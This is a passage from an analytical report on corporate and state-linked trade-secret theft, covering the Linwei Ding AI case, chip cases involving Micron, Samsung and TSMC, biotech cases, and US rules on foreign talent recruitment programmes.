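On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The one-day difference may matter to Ding, who is not a US citizen, because immigration law generally treats a theft offence with a sentence of at least a year as grounds for deportation.

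Another Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, received a longer sentence for taking self-driving car secrets as he left for the American company Uber. Rosenblatt (2020), in *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*, reports that prosecutors called his conduct "brazen and shocking". President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Without the espionage counts, Ding's punishment was therefore in the range for a theft between American competitors.

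The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, and Ding has appealed the theft convictions. Because a jury has already found him guilty of espionage, an appeals court could restore that verdict without a second trial.

On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the company behind MiraclePlus and three related investment entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The act became law in January 2023 and applies to foreign companies and people who knowingly engage in, benefit from or support significant theft of American trade secrets. It was first used in February 2026, in a case unrelated to China. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) names the targets as a Russian citizen, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in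 the United Arab Emirates.

Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the restrictions on the MiraclePlus funds. The order freezes the funds' property within American jurisdiction and prohibits almost all transactions with them. Americans may not buy significant amounts of the funds' shares or debt, and American banks may not process payments in which the funds have an interest. For a venture firm that wants its start-ups to attract foreign investors, these restrictions could be a heavier penalty than a fine.

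The United States can sanction companies that it cannot easily bring to trial, and officials do not have to prove to a jury that a foreign government benefited. The weaker standard also makes mistakes more likely. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived MiraclePlus about his product and his references. Nine months later, the State Department sanctioned MiraclePlus for backing him, citing its seed money for Zhisuan in exchange for shares. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures.

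### Walter Liew and the white pigment

The evidence of a state recipient was much stronger in the case of Walter Liew, an engineer and businessman in California. He sold Chinese companies a process for making titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, plastics and paper. The American chemical company DuPont had developed an efficient chlorine-based version that Chinese producers had failed to match.

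According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, the indictment alleged that Chinese officials had made the process a priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Liew to obtain it. He recruited former DuPont employees. Between 1998 and 2011, he allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the Pangang Group, a state-owned steel and titanium producer. Before the trial, one of his lawyers maintained that Liew had only public information (Taipei Times, 2012). A jury convicted Liew of economic espionage in 2014, and he was sentenced to 15 years.

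Liew had contracts with a state-owned group and supplied it with technology for years, so prosecutors did not have to infer from later events whom he meant to benefit. Ding had no such contract when he uploaded Google's files. Section 1831 covers any trade secret, whether or not the technology has military uses, so it applied in Liew's case, which involved a better way of making white paint.

Prosecutors then spent fourteen years trying to convict the buyer. They charged Pangang and three subsidiaries in 2012, the first such case against a company owned by the Chinese state. The companies argued for years that prosecutors had not properly delivered the summons, and the dispute helped prompt a 2016 change in the federal rules. The companies then claimed foreign states' immunity from prosecution. A federal appeals court rejected one version of that claim in 2021 and another in 2025.

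The immunity rulings show that prosecutors can treat a company as an arm of the Chinese state when they bring espionage charges, even if the company lacks a state's immunity from trial. The immunity statute covers a company only if the state directly owns a majority of it, and the Chinese government held its interest in Pangang indirectly. The Economic Espionage Act uses a much broader definition, which can include companies that a government merely controls or sponsors.

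After the government won these arguments, the trial opened on 7 July 2026. On 13 July the Justice Department permanently dismissed the charges without explaining why. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026) reports the lawyer David Ryan's view that it is "highly unusual" for the government to abandon such a case once it has reached a jury. Much of the conduct was decades old, which would have made it harder to prove, but whether this led to the dismissal is unknown. The dismissal leaves Liew's conviction intact and is not a jury finding that Pangang was innocent. An earlier economic espionage case against a state-backed company, the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, ended in acquittal in 2024.

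### The verdict against Huawei

Prosecutors had more success against Huawei, where they did not have to prove any benefit to the Chinese government. They charged the telecommunications company with conspiring to steal trade secrets under Section 1832, and with fraud and sanctions violations. *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports that a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts on 24 November 2026. The jury acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice.

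The indictment accused Huawei of selling routers that contained source code copied from the American company Cisco. It also alleged that someone working for Huawei had photographed the circuits of a competitor's device at a trade show. A Huawei worker removed part of a phone-testing robot from a T-Mobile laboratory so that colleagues could photograph and measure it.

Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, argued that prosecutors had built a conspiracy from the misconduct of a few among more than 200,000 employees. He said that much of the allegedly stolen material was public, and that Huawei had recalled the routers and strengthened its rules after the copied code was discovered more than twenty years ago. The jury found that the company had conspired to steal secrets, but acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy, the broadest charge, which alleged that Huawei had operated as a criminal enterprise.

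Huawei plans to appeal and could face billions of dollars in penalties at its sentencing in September 2027. The company now makes China's leading alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, but the thefts prosecutors described involved telecommunications equipment from an earlier period. The verdict is evidence about how Huawei treated its competitors' secrets, but it does not explain how the company learned to design AI chips.

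### Is a Chinese company's gain the state's gain?

Many American officials see little difference between a Chinese company and the Chinese state. After the jury convicted Ding, FBI official Roman Rozhavsky said in the U.S. Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that the theft was committed "on behalf of China's government." The think tank FDD took the same view in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

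This view is reasonable because the Chinese government sets goals for private AI companies, invests in them, buys their products and can demand their help with intelligence work. Ding understood this connection and cited the State Council's AI plan in a presentation for investors. If Zhisuan had built a supercomputer with Google's designs, government agencies and public universities could have used it, even if Ding did not have them in mind in 2022.

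Opponents of this reasoning say it assumes what prosecutors have to prove. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* argues that "a commercial recipient in China is not the government of China". Most governments want their technology companies to succeed. If that were enough, almost any theft for a foreign company would be economic espionage, and the act's definition of a foreign instrumentality would be pointless. The assumption can also lead prosecutors to treat the same conduct differently depending on the country involved. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had concerned another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

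The officials' argument is more useful for setting security policy than for proving a crime. Beijing can probably obtain what a Chinese company has, and a government should consider such eventual users when deciding how closely to guard a technology. But a criminal court has to decide what one person knew or intended on particular dates. Ding's theft is also poor evidence of how often China's government acquires AI covertly, because no intelligence officer is known to have chosen the target or asked for the files. In the GE case, a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, did both to obtain engine designs. The available evidence suggests that Ding stole for his own business and later hoped to sell to the state.

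Prosecutors can still punish such a theft without proving that a government stood to gain. Section 1832 carries up to ten years in prison per count, and it was enough to convict both Ding and Huawei. Adding an espionage charge raises the maximum by five years per count and draws public attention to the foreign threat, but prosecutors must then prove a government connection that they may only suspect.

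## Recruited insiders in chips and biotechnology

Linwei Ding had no state customer when he copied Google's files, but in older cases from chips and biotechnology, the insider often had a recipient waiting, such as a new employer, a business partner or a former colleague. Many of these cases are also old enough to show whether the recipient ever made anything with the secrets.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

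Micron, an American company, is one of three firms that make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. In 2016 local authorities in the Chinese province of Fujian backed a new competitor, Fujian Jinhua. Jinhua had money and a factory site but no technology, so it paid the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to develop a manufacturing process.

UMC had no suitable process either, but it had begun hiring people who knew Micron's. In 2015 it recruited Stephen Chen, the head of a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan, and later put him in charge of negotiating with Jinhua. Chen hired two engineers from his old company. One of them, Kenny Wang, downloaded more than 900 confidential Micron files before he left and kept them on external drives and in personal cloud storage. After UMC's IT department noticed Micron material on a company computer, Chen approved two laptops that were not connected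 to UMC's network, which let the engineers keep using the material unnoticed.

According to Micron's later lawsuit, Jinhua exposed the theft in October 2016, when its slides at a recruiting event in Silicon Valley used Micron's internal code names. Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in February 2017. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2020 to receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua.

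Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua, a state-owned company, after a non-jury trial. She ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. The judge in Ding's case found a theft but no link to the state, whereas Jinhua's link to the state was plain but prosecutors could not prove the company's role in the theft. A customer that pays a contractor for a process does not necessarily know where the contractor got it, so the arrangement protected Jinhua whether or not anyone intended it to.

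The acquittal came too late to help Jinhua's original plans. In October 2018, three days before prosecutors announced the charges, the US Commerce Department cut the company off from American equipment. UMC stopped work on the project, and Jinhua's factory stalled before it reached mass production. Micron told Tom's Hardware that it had settled its own dispute with Jinhua before the verdict (*Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges*).

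### Hao Zhang's radio filters

Hao Zhang and Wei Pang met as doctoral students in California, where they worked on tiny filters that let a phone pick out one radio frequency from many. Zhang then joined Skyworks and Pang joined Avago, both American makers of such parts. Nobody in China recruited them to steal. Courthouse News reports that Zhang and others started a competing business in China in 2006, and that he and Pang later brought in Tianjin University, a state institution.

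According to the US Department of Justice, the two engineers shared their employers' secrets with each other and with partners in China while they worked in the United States. They left for Tianjin in 2009 and became professors. Following university officials' plan, they set up a company in the Cayman Islands, which obscured the technology's origin. They also formed a joint venture with the university, ROFS Microsystems, to mass-produce the filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Professor Jailed for Stealing US Trade Secrets* lists recipes, source code, specifications and design layouts among the files they allegedly took.

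Zhang exposed himself by seeking patents in his own name. Avago came across the applications in 2011 and recognised its own technology in them. That year Pang's former boss, in China for a conference, visited the Tianjin laboratory and saw more of Avago's technology there. Police could not arrest Zhang until he flew to the United States in May 2015. Prosecutors charged five others with him, including Pang, but those five stayed in China, out of reach.

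In 2020 Judge Edward Davila convicted Zhang of economic espionage and theft and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. According to the US Department of Justice, the judge found that Zhang had intended to start a business with the stolen information and knew this would benefit state bodies, including the university. The university had been part of the plan before Zhang left his job, so his case did not have the timing problem that undid the espionage verdict against Ding.

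ROFS went on to sell filters in China, so it got a working product from people who had spent years in the field and brought the documents with them. Avago had needed more than twenty years to develop the process.

### Samsung, SK Hynix and CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the most successful company in these cases. It started in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016 with local government money and is now China's leading maker of DRAM. South Korean prosecutors say it built its business partly on secrets from Samsung, which it obtained by hiring Samsung's staff.

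Digitimes reports that CXMT recruited former Samsung employees when it was being formed, including a department head named Kim and a researcher named Jeon. Kim allegedly obtained technical data with help from people still inside Samsung. In February 2025 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison over Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process, and a supplier's employee to two and a half years. Digitimes also reports that prosecutors had asked for 20 and 10 years respectively, and that the ruling could be appealed.

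On 22 April 2026, Jeon was also sentenced to seven years in prison. Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reports that the court considered the data a national core technology, a category that South Korean law protects especially strictly. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* describes the material as more than 600 detailed manufacturing steps. The court found that Jeon had received 2.9 billion won (just under $2 million) from CXMT over six years, including stock options (PC Gamer). That is roughly $330,000 a year, which could pass for a senior engineer's salary, so the payments alone would not have revealed a theft.

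In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten people in the case, including former Samsung employees and members of CXMT's development team. The prosecutors said one researcher had copied process steps by hand, which leaves no trace in a company's computer logs. They also accused CXMT's recruits of using front companies and agreeing on a coded message to send if the authorities caught them.

SamMobile (2025) reports that the leak of Samsung's 600-step plan enabled CXMT to make 10-nanometre-class chips from 2023 and cost Samsung about 5 trillion won. In August 2026 a former Samsung employee, already sentenced over the plan, testified that CXMT had sought to use it to develop its own processes. According to Farooqui (2026), in *Top China memory firm wanted to use stolen Samsung secrets*, Samsung had spent five years on that generation of chips. The witness may have wanted to shift blame to CXMT,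 but the testimony fits the documents and the hiring pattern.

CXMT also had lawful sources. It acquired a large archive of technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and was already selling DRAM in 2019. It could buy much of its equipment from the same suppliers as Samsung. The stolen steps probably saved it much trial and error as it moved to newer chips, but the 5 trillion won estimate makes sense only if CXMT would otherwise have stayed far behind.

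In 2022 an employee of SK Hynix, South Korea's other big memory maker, printed thousands of pages about chip manufacturing shortly before moving to Huawei, and a court convicted her in 2024. Choi Jin-seog, a former executive of both Samsung and SK Hynix, founded a chipmaker in Chengdu with the city's money. South Korean police say he used Samsung's technology and had a working test chip in 2022, little more than a year after starting work on the plant. The business collapsed once the investigation began.

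### Taiwan's search for disguised employers

Taiwan tries to stop the hiring itself. A Chinese business needs a government permit to operate there, and few technology companies can get one, so some hide their ownership. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau accused the Chinese chipmaker SMIC of recruiting through a local subsidiary that posed as a company from Samoa (Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*). Other Chinese companies ask a non-Chinese national to set up the business for them. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* reports offers of five to ten times the average pay.

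The bureau now raids many such companies at once, and its sweeps have grown since spring 2022. By then it had opened investigations into about 100 Chinese companies, and prosecutors had charged seven since the start of 2021 (Taipei Times).

| Sweep | Companies | Places searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| July–August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

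The figures come from two AFP reports, *Taiwan probes 11 Chinese firms for illegal poaching of tech talent* (2026), carried by The Manila Times, and *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026). A search only begins a case, and prosecutors had charged nobody when the first of these sweeps ended. The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent* reports that no court had convicted any of the 17 companies in the latest sweep. Beijing says the companies are hiring in the ordinary way.

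Some investigations lead to convictions, but for a narrower offence than "poaching" suggests. According to Gear Live (2026), the news site Rest of World found 36 judgments from the bureau's 166 completed investigations of hidden Chinese ownership over six years. All 36 were convictions for running a technology business without approval, and 33 of the companies did research or chip design. Prosecutors therefore proved that the companies had concealed who owned them, but did not have to prove that any engineer had brought secrets from a previous employer.

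That makes the law practical to enforce, because investigators can trace money and registrations more easily than what someone remembers. The law also causes some of the secrecy, since a Chinese chip designer that wants an office in Taiwan has a reason to disguise itself even if it intends only to employ people for their general skills. Taiwan loses the engineers' work either way, which may be reason enough for the law if a government is worried about tacit knowledge.

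### TSMC's secrets and a Japanese supplier

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish the theft of "national core key technologies", mainly with China in mind. The first company convicted under the new rules was the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment.

Chen Li-ming, a TSMC engineer, left for Tokyo Electron's marketing division and asked former colleagues for help. In August 2023 he met one of them, Wu Ping-chun, in a visitors' room at TSMC's headquarters, where Wu opened a file about the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop (Domino Theory). TSMC was about to make its most advanced chips with this process. Prosecutors said that the information, including secrets about etching equipment, was photographed so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines and win more orders from TSMC.

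AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the court found Chen was trying to improve his own performance at work. No one showed that the Japanese government was involved. TSMC found irregularities in an internal investigation and went to the authorities in July 2025.

On 30 July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court made Chen's ten-year sentence final, along with six years for another former TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh. Wu and a third engineer, who did not appeal, received three years and two years. The court's suspended penalty requires Tokyo Electron Taiwan to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury, about $5 million in all (Taipei Times). The subsidiary decided not to appeal (Lee 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). Its parent had said earlier that it found no evidence of a leak to third parties, but investigators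 found TSMC's secrets still in the subsidiary's cloud storage (Taipei Times, after the trial). It is not known whether the information improved any machine.

Chen's prison sentence for helping a Japanese supplier is several times as long as Zhang's for helping a Chinese state university. The difference comes from the two countries' laws and how much Taiwan depends on TSMC, so sentence length is a poor guide to how much was lost.

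A case linked to China followed in July 2026, when prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, for allegedly conspiring with a Hong Kong resident to found a semiconductor analysis company in mainland China. They accuse him of trying to recruit Taiwanese staff for it and of copying TSMC documents to show to investors (Domino Theory). TSMC discovered the copying and recovered all 21 documents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026). Prosecutors are seeking a seven-year sentence. They say the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network with links to the Chinese military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*), but no court has yet tested that claim.

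Taiwan also investigated Lo Wei-jen, a senior TSMC executive who moved to the American chipmaker Intel in 2025. A Taipei judge told Resilience Media that the case had made no progress. The case is awkward to pursue because Lo works in the United States, Taiwan's most important protector.

### Medicines and farm software

Biotechnology cases tend to be smaller, and scientists usually start them. Yu Xue, who worked on cancer drugs at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in Pennsylvania, founded Renopharma in Nanjing with friends. She sent them confidential GSK research while she still worked there. Local authorities in China gave Renopharma subsidies and free laboratory space. Xue pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to steal trade secrets, and much of the evidence came from her emails.

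Prosecutors wanted the sentence to reflect what GSK had spent on the research. The judge found that they had not proved a loss, and gave Xue eight months in prison. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. There is no sign that Renopharma ever sold a drug, which would have taken years of trials.

Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple, had more commercial success. Each worked for about ten years in a research laboratory at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio. They studied exosomes, tiny particles released by cells that may help doctors diagnose and treat diseases. In 2015, while still at the hospital, they set up a company in China to sell exosome isolation kits based on the hospital's methods. They also received money from Chinese state bodies. An American company, Avalon GloboCare, later took control of the business in exchange for cash and shares. Zhou and Chen pleaded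 guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets and commit wire fraud, and in 2021 judges sentenced Chen to 30 months in prison and Zhou to 33.

Making the kits required neither a factory on the scale of a chip plant nor clinical trials, so two people who knew the method could turn it into a product themselves, which is rare among these cases.

Haitao Xiang's case is the closest parallel to that of a departing AI researcher. Xiang was an imaging scientist at Monsanto and its subsidiary The Climate Corporation, whose software advised farmers on their fields. The company's secrets included the Nutrient Optimizer, an algorithm that predicted what the soil needed. Xiang used his experience at Monsanto to promote himself to a Chinese government talent programme. After the programme selected him, he resigned, and in June 2017 he went to the airport with a one-way ticket to China. Federal officials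 searched him before the flight and copied the data on his devices, but let him leave.

Officials had the small storage device containing the algorithm before Xiang left the United States, but investigators did not find the algorithm on it until later. By then he was working for the Institute of Soil Science, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Police arrested him when he returned to the United States in 2019. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit economic espionage and was sentenced to 29 months in prison in 2022. There is no public evidence that the institute used the algorithm.

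### Who made the first move

Sorted by who began them, the cases look less like a single campaign than they do in official speeches.

| Technology and recipient | Who began it | Link to a state | Result for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron's DRAM: UMC and Jinhua | Recruiter | Jinhua is state-owned; acquitted | No mass production as planned |
| Avago and Skyworks filters: Tianjin venture | Employees | State university, found at trial | Filters on sale |
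| Samsung's DRAM: CXMT | Recruiter | Local government funding | DRAM on sale |
| TSMC's 2-nanometre process: Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Recruiter | None shown | Unknown |
| GSK's cancer research: Renopharma | Employees | Local subsidies | No known drug |
| Exosome methods: the couple's company | Employees | State grants | Kits on sale |
| Monsanto's algorithm: soil institute | Employee | State institute, admitted in plea | Unknown |

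"Recruiter" here means that the new employer, or someone working for it, approached people who held the secrets. In a more recent employee-led case, prosecutors in August 2026 indicted a former senior engineer at the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya for secretly filming confidential information, allegedly to win a well-paid job in China (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026)).

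The distinction matters for prevention. A company can warn its staff about suspicious offers, and a government can raid a disguised recruiter, but neither helps against someone who already wants to start a business. The distinction is less clear when a city or ministry advertises money for people who bring technology home. Xiang and the founders of Renopharma acted on their own initiative, but they knew or soon learned that support was available. A state can encourage theft this way without choosing a target or knowing about the crime.

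The Chengdu chipmaker's case comes close to the standard sequence that many accounts describe, in which someone makes an offer, the employee copies files before leaving, a new or disguised company receives the files, and local government provides the money. Most of the other cases differ from it in some way. Zhang had a business plan before he had a backer. Xue and the Columbus couple used their employers' research for a company in China while keeping their jobs, so a check of departing staff would have come too late. UMC was an established Taiwanese company, and Xiang went to a public institute rather than a company. At TSMC, the people with the secrets stayed in their jobs, and a former colleague visited them.

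Copying is the step that recurs most consistently across these cases. Zhang, Wang and the Samsung engineers were all experts, yet each case involved documents as well as what they remembered. This may be because expertise alone is not enough to reproduce an exact process with hundreds of steps, or because prosecutors can seldom build a case without documents.

### What court records leave out

That second explanation is an example of a selection problem. A case becomes public only if somebody notices the transfer, reports it and persuades a prosecutor to bring charges. The number of visible cases is therefore

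charged cases = transfers × share detected × share of those charged

and only the left-hand side is known. Suppose prosecutors charge half of the thefts that come to light. Twenty charges could then mean 80 thefts, if victims notice half of them, or 2,000, if they notice 2%. Nothing in the court files says which is closer. Nor do they show how many engineers changed jobs honestly, so they cannot give the share who stole.

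In Taiwan, the 36 convictions that Rest of World reported equal 22% of the 166 completed investigations, but the public database contains a case only after a judgment. The other investigations may include cases that are still in court, cases that prosecutors dropped and investigations of companies that did nothing wrong. The bureau also closed 67 investigations into trade secrets linked to China in the same period, but it did not necessarily find a theft in each one.

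A rise in cases does not show that theft is rising. Taiwan created a special unit to look for Chinese recruiters, and America's China Initiative directed prosecutors towards cases with a link to China. Both would have produced more cases even if behaviour had stayed the same. American totals can also include prosecutions of academics over undisclosed foreign ties, which are not theft cases. Thefts for companies in friendly countries get less attention, so China's share of the total may look larger than it is.

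The people in these cases are not typical either. Zhang filed patents and then flew to the United States, Jinhua showed code names to strangers, and Xiang carried the algorithm through an airport. The known cases would not include someone who copied nothing, stayed abroad and kept quiet, or a company that settled privately to avoid telling its customers it had lost secrets. Thefts that lead nowhere may also be missing, since a competing product is one of the things that alert a victim. The known cases could therefore make covert acquisition look either clumsier or more productive than it usually is.

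### From chip factories to AI laboratories

Some of the chip cases apply almost directly to AI. Training code and experiment notes take up little space, and AI researchers change employers often. A 600-step DRAM plan resembles a training recipe because both record choices that took years of failed attempts to find. Someone can write out the important parts by hand, as the Samsung researcher allegedly did, and no monitoring software will detect it.

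Detection could be harder in AI. Engineers can cut open a competitor's chip and compare its structure with their own, and Avago recognised its process in a patent application. They can learn much less from a finished model about how its developer trained it. Even if a rival publishes the weights, they do not show which data the rival rejected or which internal document a method came from. Similar results may also have an innocent explanation, since many laboratories try the same published ideas.

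The long delay between getting a chip process and earning money from it is the part of these cases that applies least to AI. A chipmaker has to install hundreds of machines from foreign suppliers and adjust them for years until enough of the chips work, which gives governments time to act after a theft. Jinhua had UMC's help and a new factory, but it could not continue without American equipment. An AI developer that already has a computing cluster can try a stolen training method within days and may release the resulting model before anyone opens an investigation. Export controls on chips can still limit how large that model is.

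## Talent programmes and undisclosed foreign ties

Haitao Xiang left Monsanto after a Chinese talent programme selected him, and Linwei Ding applied to one after copying Google's files. But thousands of other researchers have joined such programmes, and American prosecutors have accused very few of them of theft. The usual accusation is that a university scientist hid a Chinese post, or the money that came with it, from an employer or funding agency.

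### How a talent programme works

A talent programme is a government-backed scheme that offers money, posts or laboratories to attract researchers from abroad. According to ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), China set up Project 111 in 2006 to recruit 1,000 foreign experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes, and launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that Thousand Talents had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. Hannas and Chang put the number of Chinese programmes in the hundreds.

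A candidate for Thousand Talents normally needed a Chinese university, institute or company to act as host and submit the application. Experts reviewed it, and the successful candidate signed a contract. Full-time recruits had to spend at least nine months a year in China. Part-time recruits could spend as little as two months there and keep their jobs abroad, and most disputes with American employers arose from this arrangement.

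The best-known contract is Charles Lieber's. He chaired Harvard's chemistry department. Rowe (2023), in *Academic Economic Espionage?*, cites the US government's allegation that he received $50,000 a month, $150,000 a year for living expenses and nearly $1.5 million to set up a laboratory at Wuhan University of Technology. In return, he was to work "at or for" the university for at least nine months a year, proposing international projects, training young teachers and doctoral students, organising conferences, and publishing articles and applying for patents in its name. He could presumably do much of this without leaving Harvard.

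Other contracts gave the Chinese side a say in work inside an American laboratory. Jeffrey Stoff, a former US government analyst, worked on the case of a climate scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Stoff (2025) recounts in *Written Testimony of Jeffrey Stoff* that the scientist's contracts required him to bring particular Chinese researchers into his NOAA laboratory, to work on projects that his Chinese sponsors chose, and to name the Chinese institution as his main affiliation. Vanderbilt University's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs Definitions* (2025) adds that some programmes tell participants not to disclose their membership to American institutions.

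China's Thousand Talents plan became a liability once American investigators began looking into it. DTEX's *China’s Talent Acquisition Ecosystem Through an Insider Risk Lens* (2026) reports that references to the plan became rarer while recruitment continued through local schemes, university posts and programmes with new names. A list of suspect programmes therefore goes out of date quickly. In 2023 Reuters identified one of the newly named programmes, Qiming, which recruited for fields such as semiconductors, did not publish the names of its recruits, and offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000).

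Many other countries pay to attract scientists. Germany's Humboldt Professorship, for example, gives up to €5 million over five years to a researcher who moves to a German university. China's embassy in Washington similarly described Thousand Talents as a way to "promote talent flow between China and other countries", according to Defense One's *The Trump Administration Drove Him Back to China* (2020).

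Stoff accepts that the basic goals are similar but considers the Chinese programmes different in kind. He points out that their recruits work under contract to the Chinese state, which runs databases of overseas experts to choose its targets and provides venture capital to turn their research into products. The part-time contracts are the clearest difference. A Humboldt professor moves to Germany and works for a German university, whereas Lieber and the NOAA scientist owed work to Chinese institutions while they worked full-time for American ones.

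### The American legal definition

Congress defined foreign talent recruitment programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which distinguishes ordinary programmes from "malign" ones. White House guidance, reproduced in the University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*, defines the ordinary category very broadly, as any position or activity for which a foreign government, or an organisation based abroad, compensates someone directly. Compensation includes research funding, free travel and honorific titles. The guidance exempts some common activities. The University of Arkansas' *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* lists among these exemptions sabbaticals and visiting posts that do not conflict with the funding agency's interests, as well as prizes such as the Nobel.

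A programme is malign if it meets two further conditions. First, the researcher must receive the compensation in exchange for at least one of nine things, which *Title 42* of the U.S. Code lists as follows.

| Clause | What the researcher does or accepts |
|---|---|
| (i) | Transfers non-public information or materials without permission, if an American organisation owns them or a federal award paid for them |
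| (ii) | Must recruit other researchers or trainees |
| (iii) | Sets up a laboratory or company, or takes a foreign post, in breach of the terms of a federal award |
| (iv) | Cannot leave the contract except in extraordinary circumstances |
| (v) | Has less capacity to carry out a federal award, or must do work that largely duplicates one |
| (vi) | Must apply for and win money from the foreign government's funding agencies, with the foreign institution as recipient |
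| (vii) | Must omit the American employer or funder from acknowledgements, against their rules |
| (viii) | Must hide participation from the employer or federal agency |
| (ix) | Has a conflict of interest or commitment that breaches the terms of a federal award |

Second, the sponsor must be China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country that the secretary of state designates, or an organisation based in one of them. Universities and programmes on certain Defense Department lists also count.

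Researchers on federal awards must disclose any talent programme contract, and agencies may not fund a proposal that includes a member of a malign talent programme. The ban took effect in August 2024. The law also forbids agencies to target or stigmatise researchers because of their race, ethnicity or national origin.

Only the first clause is about taking something. The other eight are about a researcher's time, candour or freedom to leave, and a contract can breach these clauses even if all the research is published. The sponsor matters as much as the terms. A contract that forbids a researcher to leave is malign if a Chinese university offers it, but usually not if a Canadian one does.

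### Membership, non-disclosure, divided time and theft

Membership of a talent programme is not a crime for a university scientist, although public debate often treats it as a form of spying. Since 2024, university scientists who belong to a malign programme can lose federal funding. Federal employees face stricter rules because the law restricts their outside pay, which is partly why NOAA's scientist faced criminal charges.

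Failing to disclose a foreign post may break a university's or funding agency's rules without being a crime. To convict a researcher of making a false statement, prosecutors have to prove that the statement was deliberately false and could have affected a government decision, and they have often failed.

When a researcher divides working time between two employers, the dispute is about which work each employer is paying for. A NOAA scientist spent two months a year working in China, more than his annual leave allowed, and certified that he had been at work in the United States. An employer can lose a good deal of paid working time this way even if no information leaves the country.

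Information has to be secret to be stolen, and universities have fewer secrets than companies because their scientists publish most of what they find. Rowe argues that this openness makes economic espionage at universities very hard to prosecute.

Li Chen, who conspired to steal exosome research from a children's hospital in Ohio, also applied to several Chinese talent plans, according to a Justice Department statement quoted by the National Association of Scholars. But applying to a talent plan does not prove theft, and neither does failing to disclose a foreign post.

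### Four professors

The Justice Department announced the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and trade-secret theft. One goal was to develop a strategy for dealing with "non-traditional collectors", meaning people, such as university researchers, whom China might persuade to transfer technology. In April 2020 the official in charge said he wanted all 94 US attorneys' offices to bring cases.

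Lieber's prosecution was the one that succeeded. He had received more than $15 million from the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health, both of which require grant holders to disclose foreign support. In 2018 he told investigators that nobody had asked him to join Thousand Talents. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements and of tax offences related to his income from China. He served two days in prison and six months of house arrest, and paid a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution.

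He moved to Shenzhen in April 2025. Malay Mail (2026), carrying a Reuters investigation, reports that he now directs i-BRAIN, a state-funded institute for connecting electronics to the brain. The institute has its own chip-printing machine and access to a centre with 2,000 primate cages. At Harvard he shared similar equipment and is not known to have worked with primates. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called him "Exhibit A" for the weakness of American legal tools. His conviction, for lying about past ties, gave the government no power to stop him working abroad after his sentence. It may also have encouraged him to move, since a felony conviction makes it harder to return to a leading American laboratory.

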